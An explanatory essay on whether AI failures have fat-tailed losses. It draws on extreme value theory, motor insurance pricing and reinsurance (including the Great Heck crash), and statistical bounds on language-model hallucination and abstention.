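# Fat-tailed failures in AI systems and the limits of modelling them from few incidents

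## What a fat tail is

A risk has a fat tail when a few very large losses make up much of the total. Pandemic deaths follow this pattern, and so do marine liability claims, made against shipowners by people their ships have harmed. The usual contrast is human height, which has a thin tail. Some people are very tall, but nobody is tall enough to shift the average of a crowd. A modest number of past losses gives a fair picture of future losses when the tail is thin, but it can mislead badly when the tail is fat, because the losses that matter most are the least likely to have happened yet.

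Insurers and AI researchers now ask which kind of risk AI poses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that losses from AI agents (systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight) "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling the extremes. Assessing that claim from the incidents seen so far requires distinguishing some statistical ideas that people often confuse.

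### Frequency and severity

Insurers describe a risk by its frequency, which is how often losses occur, and its severity, which is how large each loss is. A thousand losses of $1,000 cost as much as one loss of $1 million, but an insurer that covers frequent small losses learns its costs within months, while one that covers rare large losses may collect premiums for years before learning them.

The rate of failures and the severity of the worst ones can move in opposite directions, and in AI they may be doing so. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, built one index of AI incidents and another of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. But the worst cases seemed to become more severe. In 2022 the notable failure was an Air Canada chatbot that invented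 a refund policy. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search feature, which Wolf River blames for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. Several wrongful-death suits have followed.

Trout and colleagues call the frequency data too noisy and too short for strong conclusions. Their severity data is even weaker evidence about the shape of the tail. If the number of incidents doubles every year, incidents of record severity will keep occurring even if the tail is thin, because each year brings more chances for an extreme one.

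### Two meanings of "the long tail"

People who build AI systems mostly use "long tail" to mean the many situations that each occur rarely, such as a mattress lying across a motorway, rather than to describe losses. *SAIL* (2026), which proposes a method for predicting how nearby vehicles and pedestrians will move, attributes poor predictions in rare, dangerous scenes to the "long-tail distribution" of driving data. It also notes that researchers have no consistent definition of a long-tail case, as does *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022). *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses "heavy-tail events" to mean situations that the designers did not foresee, regardless of how much harm they cause. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by contrast, uses "long tail events" to mean events that are both rare and hugely damaging, such as the 2008 financial crisis and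 COVID-19.

The tail of inputs describes how often each kind of situation occurs, while the tail of losses describes amounts of money or harm. Suppose a chatbot often gets the birth years of minor poets wrong. There are a great many minor poets and hardly anyone asks about any one of them, so the inputs have a very long tail. The bot may fail on most of these poets, but the losses have a thin tail because no single wrong answer does much harm.

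Rare inputs do not always cause failures. According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), the conditions a self-driving car must handle have a long-tailed and perhaps heavy-tailed distribution, but a rare case is not necessarily difficult, even if it never came up during development. An ordinary input can also cause an enormous loss if the same faulty answer goes to a million customers at once.

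So rare inputs do not by themselves imply fat-tailed losses. That conclusion also requires that failures in unfamiliar situations sometimes cause vastly larger losses than usual, with no low limit on their size. This may well be true of some AI systems, but it needs separate evidence, which a count of unfamiliar situations does not provide.

### The tail index

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) illustrates the difference between thin and fat tails with a thought experiment. If two people chosen at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, by far the most likely explanation is that each is about 2.05 metres tall. But if two people chosen at random have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is that one has nearly all of it and the other has about $1,000.

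Under a normal distribution, which has a thin tail, the chance of a value more than three standard deviations above the mean is 0.00135, so the chance of two such values in a row is about 1.8 in a million. The chance of a single value more than six standard deviations above the mean is much smaller, about one in a billion. A very bad total therefore almost always comes from moderately bad events adding up when the tail is thin, but usually comes from one event when the tail is fat. This matters to insurers because, as Trout and colleagues point out, when a single loss can far exceed everything else an insurer covers, extra policies add exposure to catastrophe faster than they add premium.

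More exactly, a tail is thin if the chance of exceeding a size falls at least exponentially fast as the size grows. It is fat if the chance falls only as a power of the size. Doubling the size then divides the chance by roughly the same number each time, however large the loss already is. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, write this as

P(X > x) = x^(−1/ξ) · ℓ(x), with ξ > 0

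where X is the loss and ℓ(x) is a correction that changes so slowly that, for large x, doubling x hardly affects it. The number ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the tail index. Many authors use the exponent α = 1/ξ instead, so a small α means a fat tail.

The index ξ also covers tails that are not fat. When ξ is below 0, losses have a hard upper limit. At 0 the tail falls off exponentially or similarly, and above 0 it is fat. Once ξ reaches 1/2 the variance is infinite, so the standard deviation is useless as a measure of spread. From 1 upwards the mean is infinite too, and the average loss never settles on a finite value as more losses are included. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, stresses that the index measures the shape of a tail, not its size. Two risks can have the same mean, and the same average over their worst tenth, and still differ in how quickly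 the probability of more extreme losses falls.

Some distributions fall in between. The lognormal, a common model for insurance claims, has a tail that declines more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law. Its index is 0, but when its variance is high, a sample of ordinary size looks much like one from a fat-tailed distribution. Writers often use "heavy tail" to include the lognormal, and Taleb avoids both "heavy" and "long" for this sort of reason.

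The index can be very high for real losses. Albrecher and Beirlant cite estimates between 0.8 and 1.1 for marine liability claims, which imply infinite variance and make it doubtful that a finite mean exists. They conclude that simple insurance cover is impossible for such a risk, and that reinsurers (who insure insurers) typically take the extreme part for a negotiated premium. Pandemic deaths are worse, with Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo estimating an exponent below 1, which means an index above 1.

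No actual loss is infinite, because insurance policies have limits and a country has a finite number of buildings for a flood to destroy. In German flood losses from 1980 to 2013, Albrecher and Beirlant found that a power law fitted the mid-sized losses but not roughly the largest 15, which levelled off towards an estimated ceiling of 0.28% of the value of all buildings. A tail with a ceiling is not strictly fat, but if the ceiling is far above any loss yet observed, the power law describes every recorded loss, and the sample average is about as unreliable as it would be without a ceiling.

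### The formula for exceedances

Small losses carry little information about the tail. Statisticians who want to estimate ξ therefore choose a high threshold u and keep only the exceedances, the losses above it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and exceedances, gives a formula for how far those losses overshoot. For a very wide class of distributions, when u is high enough, the excess approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

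P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here y is the amount above the threshold, σ is a scale that depends on the units and the threshold, and ξ is the same tail index as before. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes the exponential curve, exp(−y/σ).

One formula can describe losses as different as shipwrecks and lawsuits because of how the excesses behave as the threshold rises. If they settle into a fixed shape, raising the threshold a little further must change only their scale. Only the generalized Pareto family has this property. Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Pareto models for risk management*, compare it to the normal curve, which keeps its form when normal quantities are added together and for that reason turns up as the limit of sums. Moving the threshold from u to a higher u′ keeps the shape parameter ξ and changes the scale σ to σ + ξ(u′ − u). If ξ is positive, the scale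 grows, so the larger a loss already is, the further beyond that point one should expect it to go.

This gives some justification for extrapolating past the largest loss on record, but the formula is exact only in the limit as the threshold rises. In practice, an analyst has to choose a finite threshold. Ordinary losses distort the fit if the threshold is too low, and too few losses remain to fit if it is too high. The analyst also has to estimate ξ from the data, and an estimate from a few dozen exceedances can be far off. In its standard form, the theory also assumes that the losses are independent and come from one unchanging distribution.

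### A worked example

If losses start at $1,000 and follow an exact power law with exponent α = 1.2, then ξ = 1/α is about 0.83, and the chance of a loss exceeding x thousand dollars is x^(−1.2). The mean loss is α/(α − 1) times the minimum, or $6,000.

Charpentier and Flachaire give the share of the expected total that comes from the largest fraction p of losses as p^((α−1)/α), where α is the tail exponent. If α is 1.2, the largest 1% of losses account for 0.01^(1/6), or about 46%, of the expected total. If α is 3, they account for 0.01^(2/3), or about 5%. The table compares the two cases.

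| | Exponent 1.2 (ξ ≈ 0.83) | Exponent 3 (ξ ≈ 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | $6,000 | $1,500 |
| Losses below the mean | 88% | 70% |
| Share of expected total from the largest 1% | 46% | 5% |
| Median value of the largest of 50 losses | $36,000 | $4,200 |
| Share of the mean from losses above that value | 49% | 6% |
| Average size of a loss that breaks the record | 6 times the old record | 1.5 times the old record |

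Both columns show fat-tailed distributions by the definition above, but with exponent 3, the average of 50 losses is typically within about 8% of the true mean, which is good enough for many purposes. Knowing that a distribution is fat-tailed therefore tells us rather little without an estimate of its tail index.

With exponent 1.2, the average of 50 losses usually comes out too low. In half of all such samples, the largest loss is under about $36,000. Losses above that size account for nearly half of the true mean, and these samples contain none of them. A sample whose largest loss is $36,000 will average about $3,750, against a true mean of $6,000. A sample typically needs one loss of around $120,000 to average $6,000, and only about 15% of samples have one. Roughly five samples in six average less than the true mean. The rest average more, sometimes far more, so the method is still right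 on average.

Collecting more losses does not help much either. Taleb calculates that an average taken from an "80/20" power law (exponent about 1.16) needs around 100 billion observations to be as stable as an average of 30 observations from a normal distribution.

The largest loss so far is also a poor guide to how large future losses can be. After 50 independent losses, the chance that the next one sets a record is 1 in 51, whatever the shape of the tail, because each of the 51 is equally likely to be the largest. The tail determines how far the new record exceeds the old one. With a tail exponent of 1.2, the average record-breaking loss is six times the old record, and the median is about 1.8 times. Taleb calls treating the past maximum as the worst case the "Lucretius fallacy", after the Roman poet, who wrote of people who believe the tallest mountain they have seen is the tallest there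 is. Engineers make this mistake when they build a flood wall only as high as the worst past flood, which must itself have broken an earlier record.

One partial solution is to estimate the exponent from the losses and calculate the mean from that, instead of averaging the losses directly. In Taleb's simulations with exponent 1.2 and samples of 100 and 1,000, this gave much more reliable estimates of the mean than the plain average did. The method requires that the losses follow a power law, and its result is sensitive to the exponent: an exponent of 1.1 gives a mean of $11,000, while 1.3 gives about $4,300. A modest record of fat-tailed losses can therefore still be informative, but the estimate will have a wide margin of error.

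### The claim about AI

The claim to be tested is that AI failures are fat-tailed, and so nobody can model them from the few incidents seen so far. Data are certainly scarce. According to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), systematic insurance claim histories for AI agents do not yet exist. The Washington think tank CSIS likewise finds, in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, that insurers lack the data on frequency and severity that all pricing requires. For older risks, they get these data from claims records. But a shortage of data is a different problem from a fat tail. Fifty incidents may be enough to model one risk but far too few for another, as the two columns of the table suggest.

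*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts Berliner's classic 1982 list of what makes a risk insurable. The conditions include that losses occur at random and independently of each other, that someone can assess their probability and severity, and that the largest possible loss is bounded. Applied to AI, these conditions split the claim into parts that could be true or false separately.

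Failures may cluster in situations that were rare in the training distribution, the mix of examples from which a system learned. Where failures occur affects how often they happen and how much testing it takes to observe any. The size of the losses is a separate matter, and the tail index of individual losses applies directly only to that.

Failures may also happen together. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could be a common shock, a single cause that makes many systems fail at once. A common shock can turn many small losses into a huge total. If an error costs a million customers $200 each on the same afternoon, the total is $200 million, and an insurer that had studied the $200 claims one by one would have seen no sign that such a large loss was possible.

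The last question is whether past losses remain a valid guide as AI systems change. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months, and that new uses and weaknesses appear about as fast. If systems have changed enough since last year, fifty losses from last year's systems are a poor basis for setting prices now, even if every loss is small and the tail is thin. The claim could therefore be wrong about fat tails but right that the incidents so far are not enough to set prices.

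## Motor accidents: a risk priced from its own record

Motor accidents are the standard example of a risk that insurers can price from past claims. Accidents are common, so insurers have many records of them, and next year's traffic will closely resemble this year's. Most countries require third-party liability cover, which pays for the harm a driver does to other people and their property, so insurers have especially extensive records of these claims.

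One French portfolio of this kind is public, and actuaries often test new methods on it. After cleaning, it contains 678,007 policies and 26,383 claims, according to *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025). Many of the policies ran for less than a year, so total exposure is only 358,359 policy-years. Dividing claims by exposure gives a rate of 7.36% a year, or one claim for every 13.6 years of cover.

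### From claims to a price

An insurer starts with the number of claims. The usual model is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady rate. If a driver has a yearly claim rate λ and holds a policy for v years, the chance of exactly n claims is

P(N = n) = e^(−λv) · (λv)^n / n!

The mean and the variance of N are both λv.

A single rate fits the French data badly. If every driver had a rate of 7.36%, at most about 900 policies would have produced exactly two claims, however the exposure was spread across policies. The actual number is 1,298, because some drivers are worse risks than others. Insurers therefore let the rate depend on what they know about the driver. *Calibration Bands* does this with age, region, population density and past claims, and its predicted rates range from 0.024 (one claim in about 40 years) to 1.292 (more than one a year).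 To account for differences insurers cannot observe, actuaries often replace the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which lets the rate vary from driver to driver and has a variance larger than its mean.

The French record is large enough to reveal mistakes in the model. A statistical test rejected some of the predicted rates, and a standard recalibration fixed them. But drivers with predicted rates below 0.2 account for 97.5% of the exposure, and the margin of error is wide for the few riskier drivers.

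Actuaries mostly model the size of ordinary claims with a gamma or lognormal distribution, both of which allow many small claims and some much larger ones. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (2019), for example, prices a Belgian portfolio with a Poisson model for claim frequency and a gamma model for claim size. It leaves out the very large claims, which is common practice.

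Multiplying the expected number of claims by the average claim size gives the expected cost per policy, which actuaries call the pure premium. *The partial damage loss cover ratemaking of the automobile insurance* (2017) reports 0.107 claims per policy and an average claim of 7.528 times the minimum wage in a Colombian portfolio of 184,693 policies covering damage to the driver's own car. The pure premium is therefore about 0.81 minimum wages. This calculation assumes that the number of claims and their sizes are independent. *Frequency-Severity Experience Rating based on Latent Markovian Risk Profiles* (2021) found that the two were dependent in a Dutch portfolio with 5,662 claims, so a careful insurer also models the link between them.

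Finally, the insurer adds its expenses and a margin for bad years. The margin can be small because, by the law of large numbers, the average of many independent losses approaches its expected value, provided that value is finite. If the variance is also finite, the standard deviation of the average cost per policy falls with the square root of the number of policies. In the Colombian data, the cost of one policy has a standard deviation of about 4.5 times its mean. An insurer with 1,000 such policies would need a margin of about 23% of the pure premium to cover its claims in 95% of years, while an insurer with all 184,693 would need less than 2%.

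The French data show the same stability. *Gini Score under Ties and Case Weights* (2025) uses a split of the portfolio into parts of 610,206 and 67,801 policies. The claim rate is 7.36% in the larger part and 7.35% in the smaller. This closeness is partly luck, since a sample the size of the smaller part would typically miss the true rate by about 0.14 percentage points. Even an error of that size would hardly change the price.

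### How many claims are enough

Actuaries have a conventional test for whether a record is large enough to use on its own, which they call the full credibility standard. In its classical form, the observed number of claims must have a 90% chance of falling within 5% of the expected number, μ. OpenActTexts' *Chapter 9 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the general derivation, which takes three steps:

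1. For a Poisson count, the standard deviation is √μ. An error of 5% is 0.05μ, which equals 0.05√μ standard deviations.
2. When μ is large, the count is approximately normal, and a normal variable has a 90% chance of falling within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean.
3. So 0.05√μ must be at least 1.645, which means that μ must be at least (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082.

An insurer needs about 21,600 policy-years to collect 1,082 claims at a claim rate of 5% a year, and about 14,700 at the French rate. The French portfolio has 24 times as many claims as the standard requires, so its observed overall claim rate has the same 90% probability of being within about 1% of the true rate.

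The standard depends on the number of claims, so the exposure it requires grows as claims get rarer. If a failure happens once in a million uses, observing 1,082 failures would take about a billion uses.

An insurer with fewer than 1,082 claims can still use its own record. The usual rule gives that record a weight of √(n/1,082), where n is the number of claims, and gives the remaining weight to a related figure, such as the rate for a wider class of drivers. Fifty claims would get a weight of about 21%. This works well for a new group of drivers because many similar groups already have a known rate, but it is less helpful when the whole class of risk is new.

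So far the standard covers only the number of claims. For the total cost, the claims also have to be numerous enough for their sizes to average out. OpenActTexts gives the corrected standard as

n = 1,082 × [σ_N²/μ_N + (σ_X/μ_X)²]

Here σ_N² and μ_N are the variance and mean of the number of claims, and σ_X and μ_X are the standard deviation and mean of claim size. The first term is 1 for Poisson counts and larger for negative binomial counts. In the Colombian portfolio, the standard deviation of claim size is 107.3% of the mean, so with Poisson counts the bracket is about 2.15 and the standard rises to about 2,330 claims.

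A fat tail can make the second term very large. If claim sizes follow the generalized Pareto formula all the way down to zero, the bracket equals 2(1 − ξ)/(1 − 2ξ).

| Tail index ξ | Value of the bracket | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 2 | 2,160 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 3,790 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 6,490 |
| 0.45 | 11 | 11,900 |
| 0.49 | 51 | 55,200 |
| 0.5 or more | infinite | no number is enough |

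The formula cannot be used when ξ is 1/2 or more, because σ_X is then infinite. The figures for ξ just below 1/2 are also doubtful because they assume that the total is roughly normal, which is a poor approximation when a few claims dominate it.

The record is still useful despite the breakdown. As long as ξ is below 1, the average claim still approaches the true mean, but more slowly. If ξ is 0.65, halving the typical error takes about seven times as many claims, instead of the usual four. The estimate of frequency is unaffected, so an insurer could predict the number of accidents quite accurately, but their cost much less so.

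### The fat tail of injury claims

A thin tail only partly explains why insurers can price motor risk. Damage to the policyholder's own car cannot cost much more than the car is worth, but liability for injuries can be far larger, since one crash can leave several people needing care for the rest of their lives.

Large motor claims do not fit the curves that insurers use for ordinary ones. *Robust Mixture Regressions and EM Algorithms via the Log-Truncated Likelihood* (2026) analyses 16,181 payments from a French liability data set and reports a skewness of 75.1, compared with 2 for an exponential distribution. *Phase-type distributions for claim severity regression modeling* (2021) finds signs of a power-law tail in another French data set, which mixes several kinds of motor cover. A model with a Pareto tail fits those claims much better than a gamma curve does.

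Published estimates of the tail index for large claims vary considerably. The Belgian reinsurer Secura collected 371 car claims of at least €1.2 million from several European insurers between 1988 and 2001. *A Log Probability Weighted Moment Estimator of Extreme Quantiles* (Caeiro and Prata Gomes, 2014) estimates an index of about 0.29 for these claims, which means a fat tail with finite variance. It also estimates that one in a thousand of these claims would exceed a threshold of just over €12 million.

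A different set of claims gives higher figures. *Modelling Censored Losses Using Splicing* (2016) studies 837 European motor liability claims from 1995 to 2010, 59% of them still open at the end of that period. It leaves out the most recent years, joins a thin-tailed curve for the smaller claims to a Pareto tail above €500,000, and estimates an index of 0.438. In *Combined Tail Estimation Using Censored Data and Expert Information*, Bladt, Albrecher and Beirlant (2019) start from the insurer's forecasts of the final cost of each of these claims. The forecasts imply an index of 0.48, but combining that figure with the actual payments raises it to roughly 0.65.

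The estimates from one insurer's claims fall on both sides of 1/2, so it is unclear whether the variance is finite. Much of the difficulty comes from the open claims. When Bladt and colleagues looked only at the 310 oldest claims, fewer of which were still open, the estimate from payments alone fell by about 0.2. If the index is 0.438, one in a thousand of the claims above €500,000 will exceed about €10 million. If it is 0.65, that threshold rises to about €45 million.

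### The Great Heck crash

Early on 28 February 2001, Gary Hart fell asleep while driving a Land Rover and trailer along the M62 motorway in northern England. The vehicle left the road just before a bridge, went down the embankment and stopped on the railway line below. A passenger train travelling at nearly 125 mph hit it, came off the rails and collided with a freight train. *25 Years on* (Bunce, 2026) reports that ten people died and 82 were seriously injured.

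The documented payments are lower than the £50 million that early reports estimated. Morland (2003), the High Court judge in a later dispute over the bill, *Great North Eastern Railway Ltd v Hart & Ors*, said Hart's insurers had by then paid "upwards of £22 million". Watson Woodhouse's *Selby crash insurers lose appeal* (2010) gives a figure of £22.3 million and adds that the total could eventually exceed £30 million.

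Past claims offered little guidance to a loss of this size. *Tempered Pareto-type modelling using Weibull distributions* (2020) includes a model fitted to the Secura claims that allows for an upper limit and puts it at about €9.0 million. Great Heck cost several times as much. The comparison is loose because Secura's claims came from other insurers, but it suggests how far a limit estimated from 371 large claims can fall short. The local accident record was no more informative. An expert told the court that the kilometre of westbound carriageway around the bridge had no recorded injury accidents in the six years to the end of 2000.

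A similar accident cost far less. In a case published by the National Archives, a Mr Gilman's car ended up on a railway line and was hit by two trains. The first train derailed, but nobody suffered more than minor injuries, and Mr Gilman's insurers paid £1,464,533. The judge noted that the derailed train could easily have turned over or swerved into the path of the second, with horrific consequences. The two motorists made much the same kind of mistake, and the difference of more than £20 million came mostly from what happened to the trains afterwards.

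### Why insurers can still cover it

Hart's policy had no limit on third-party claims, but Insurance Times reported that his insurer, Fortis, would bear only the first £1.5 million of the estimated £50 million bill. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, expected to pay £31 million, and another reinsurer would pay the balance.

This arrangement is called excess-of-loss reinsurance. For each claim X, the reinsurer pays the part above an agreed retention M, usually up to a limit L. Albrecher and Beirlant write this payment as min{(X − M)₊, L}, where the plus sign means the payment is zero if X is below M. If L is high enough, the insurer never pays more than M on one claim. Its own losses then have a finite variance whatever the tail index, and the credibility formula works again.

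For the generalized Pareto claims in the table with ξ = 0.65, no number of claims was enough to meet the standard. If the insurer keeps only the part of each claim up to 50 times the average, about 10,400 claims are enough. The reinsurer covers the rest, which is only about 9% of the expected cost but was the source of the infinite variance.

Past claims are much less help in pricing that 9%. *Modelling Censored Losses Using Splicing* uses Danish fire claims to illustrate the problem. The largest was 263 million kroner, so for cover that starts at 300 million, the plain average of past payments gives a price of zero. Two fat-tailed models that fit the record about equally well give expected costs of about 35,000 and 99,000 kroner per claim. Reinsurers cope by spreading such risks across many insurers and countries, borrowing data from related risks and asking experts. Albrecher and Beirlant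 note that reinsurers sometimes have to set a price without a single past loss to work from.

In many countries, motor policies also have a limit, which caps the insurer's loss as a retention does. But the driver bears any loss above the limit, or the victims do if the driver cannot pay.

Reinsurance of individual claims does not help much if many claims rise together. If a hard winter or a jump in medical costs raises every driver's expected cost by 5%, the average cost per policy also rises by 5%, however many policies the insurer has. Motor insurers can withstand this because such shared increases are usually modest and most crashes involve only a few vehicles.

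Motor insurers also benefit because claim patterns change slowly. An insurer with 21,600 policies and a 5% claim rate reaches 1,082 claims in about a year. One with 2,160 policies needs about ten years, and its record is useful only if the early years still resemble the present. Motor claims from those years mostly do, after an adjustment for inflation.

Motor liability is therefore insurable despite its fat tail, under conditions that the AI cases may or may not meet:

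- **Enough claims for a known exposure.** Insurers know how many policy-years produced their claims, and a large one can collect 1,082 claims within a year.
- **Near-independence.** One driver's crash rarely makes another driver's crash more likely. Customers whose AI systems run on the same underlying model may not have this protection.
- **Slow change.** The risk stays much the same for longer than it takes to collect the record. Trout and colleagues expect actuarial models of frontier AI to lag behind the technology, and even a driverless car needs a claims record of its own.
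- **A finite average loss.** The estimates above run from 0.29 to about 0.65. All are below 1, so pooling more policies still makes the average cost more predictable, which can fail when the mean is infinite.
- **A cap on what the insurer keeps.** Reinsurers take the largest claims, or a policy limit leaves them with someone else. Either way, the insurer can survive being wrong about the tail.

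## Language models on rare facts and tasks

A language model learns from text and is least reliable on subjects that the text hardly mentions. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, developers adjust it to reduce its average error in predicting the next word. A topic that makes up a billionth of the text has a billionth of the weight in that average, so small improvements on common topics reduce the average error far more than getting a rare topic right.

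Language has many rare topics. Words and names roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common item appears about a tenth as often as the most common one, and the thousandth about a thousandth as often. If mentions of a million people followed this pattern exactly, the 1,000 most famous would get 52% of them. The other 999,000 would share the rest, each averaging about a thousandth as many mentions as the average person in the top 1,000.

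The problem gets worse if people ask about different things from those in the training text, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift. A motor insurer would face it if it used records of city drivers to set prices for country drivers. For language models, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes shifts in language, subject and task, and says that performance can drop abruptly when the shift is severe, as with highly specialised jargon.

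### The Good-Turing estimate

In 1953, I. J. Good published a simple method for estimating how much a sample leaves out, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The share of observations whose kind appears exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind.

Suppose a chatbot is asked for 20 birthdays: eight times for Albert Einstein's, five for Marie Curie's, three for Alan Turing's, and four for those of people who are each asked about only once. The estimated chance that the next question is about someone new is 4/20, or 20%.

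We can see why this works by removing each of the 20 questions in turn and checking whether the same person appears among the other 19. The person is new only for the four questions that nobody repeated, so 20 tries give four new people.

The algebra is short. If kind i comes up with probability pᵢ, the chance that it appears exactly once in N independent observations is N·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by N gives the expected share of once-seen observations:

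Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1)

After only N − 1 observations, the next one is of kind i with probability pᵢ, and kind i is still unseen with probability (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1), so the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is the same sum. The estimate is therefore exactly right on average for a sample of N − 1 observations, and the difference between N − 1 and N hardly matters when N is large.

A single estimate can still be well off. In the birthday example, the typical error is about 10 percentage points, and it shrinks roughly with the square root of N. The method needs no assumption about how common each kind is, but it needs independent observations from an unchanging source. An analyst can also use it to estimate the frequency of rare road situations or kinds of AI incident, but not their severity.

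### A lower bound on invented facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to work out how often a language model must hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements. Their result covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could deduce from other facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. It does not cover systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, because a model can learn the rule behind them.

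The argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated language model produces each kind of statement about as often as it occurs in real text. If 20% of the facts in new text are absent from the training data, about 20% of a calibrated model's output must be statements that are also absent from it. The training data doesn't show which of these statements are true, and far more of the possible ones are false than true, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

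In the simplest version of the result, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

Here F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible falsehoods, and n is the number of training documents. Kalai and Vempala assume the documents are independent samples, each with at most one fact and no errors, and that the model writes without a prompt. They also assume no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version of the bound with weaker assumptions becomes vacuous once the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen statements.

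Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their bound, again with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears only once with a real answer, W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about half a percentage point. If 20% of the examples are once-seen birthdays and there are a billion examples, a calibrated model must get at least 19% of birthday questions wrong. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%, because the third term is much larger.

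The calculation uses the birthdays seen once in training to estimate how often questions will concern birthdays the model never saw, where it can only guess. The model may still get the once-seen birthdays right. The calculation also assumes that users' questions have the same mix as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when the mix differs.

In a body of text that may include most of the public web, how many facts appear only once depends on the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala doubt that hallucinated article titles are inevitable, because even an uncited article usually turns up on several websites. Minutes of public meetings, however, contain many unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. If the frequencies of facts follow a power law, adding data only slowly reduces the share of the text made up of facts seen once. For example, if the r-th most common fact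 appears with frequency proportional to r^(−1.25), ten times as much text reduces that share by only 37%, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 100,000 times as much.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on very simple models trained on samples of 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. The theory predicts an increase, but miscalibration also rose, so the errors did not increase one for one. Samples with a heavier tail of repetition counts had fewer once-seen facts because repeats took up more of the sample, so a fat tail in how often facts appear does not necessarily mean more errors.

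### What abstaining changes

These bounds apply to models that have been pretrained but not trained further. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. It would be a poorly calibrated model of language, so the bounds would not apply to it.

Developers can encourage abstaining in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but current practice often discourages it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Under such scoring, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues also asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

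"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine. A guess that is right with probability p then scores p − 9(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.9. Miao and Kearns reduced hallucination by repeating some training examples to make models deliberately miscalibrated. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples cut false statements by up to 40% without reducing accuracy.

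Recent models still do not reliably abstain when asked about things they don't know. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up 62,411 concepts, such as "levamisole dermatitis", and tested 23 models on all or some of them. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain about 6% of the time when asked whether an invented term existed, and 42% of the time when asked what it meant. Across models and question types, abstention rates for invented concepts correlated strongly with those for rare real concepts (0.78) but only weakly with those for common ones (0.31). *HalluHard* (2026) found that models did worse on obscure real facts than on fabricated ones, so tests with invented terms may understate the problem. Web search often helps with invented terms because it finds nothing, but a search for a rare real term may return a few pages that do not settle the question.

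### Likely and unlikely answers

Rarity can also affect performance on tasks that require no obscure facts. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simple tasks with one correct answer, such as decoding a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet. A person who can decode one such message can decode any other, whatever its content.

"Embers of Autoregression" took 100 sentences from an online news service and replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length. Shuffling most of the words then gave a third, even less likely set. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages written in a simple cipher when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

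Bayes' rule suggests why. The best answer maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

If a language model decodes a cipher imperfectly, several candidates remain possible, and it is more likely to output a common sentence than a rare one. How common the sentence is should not matter, because only one output fits the input. How common the task is also affects performance. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is about 60 times more common online than one that shifts each letter by two, and GPT-4 did much better on it. In one message with a two-place shift, the correct answer was "Well, if they don't come, so be it", but GPT-4 gave "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

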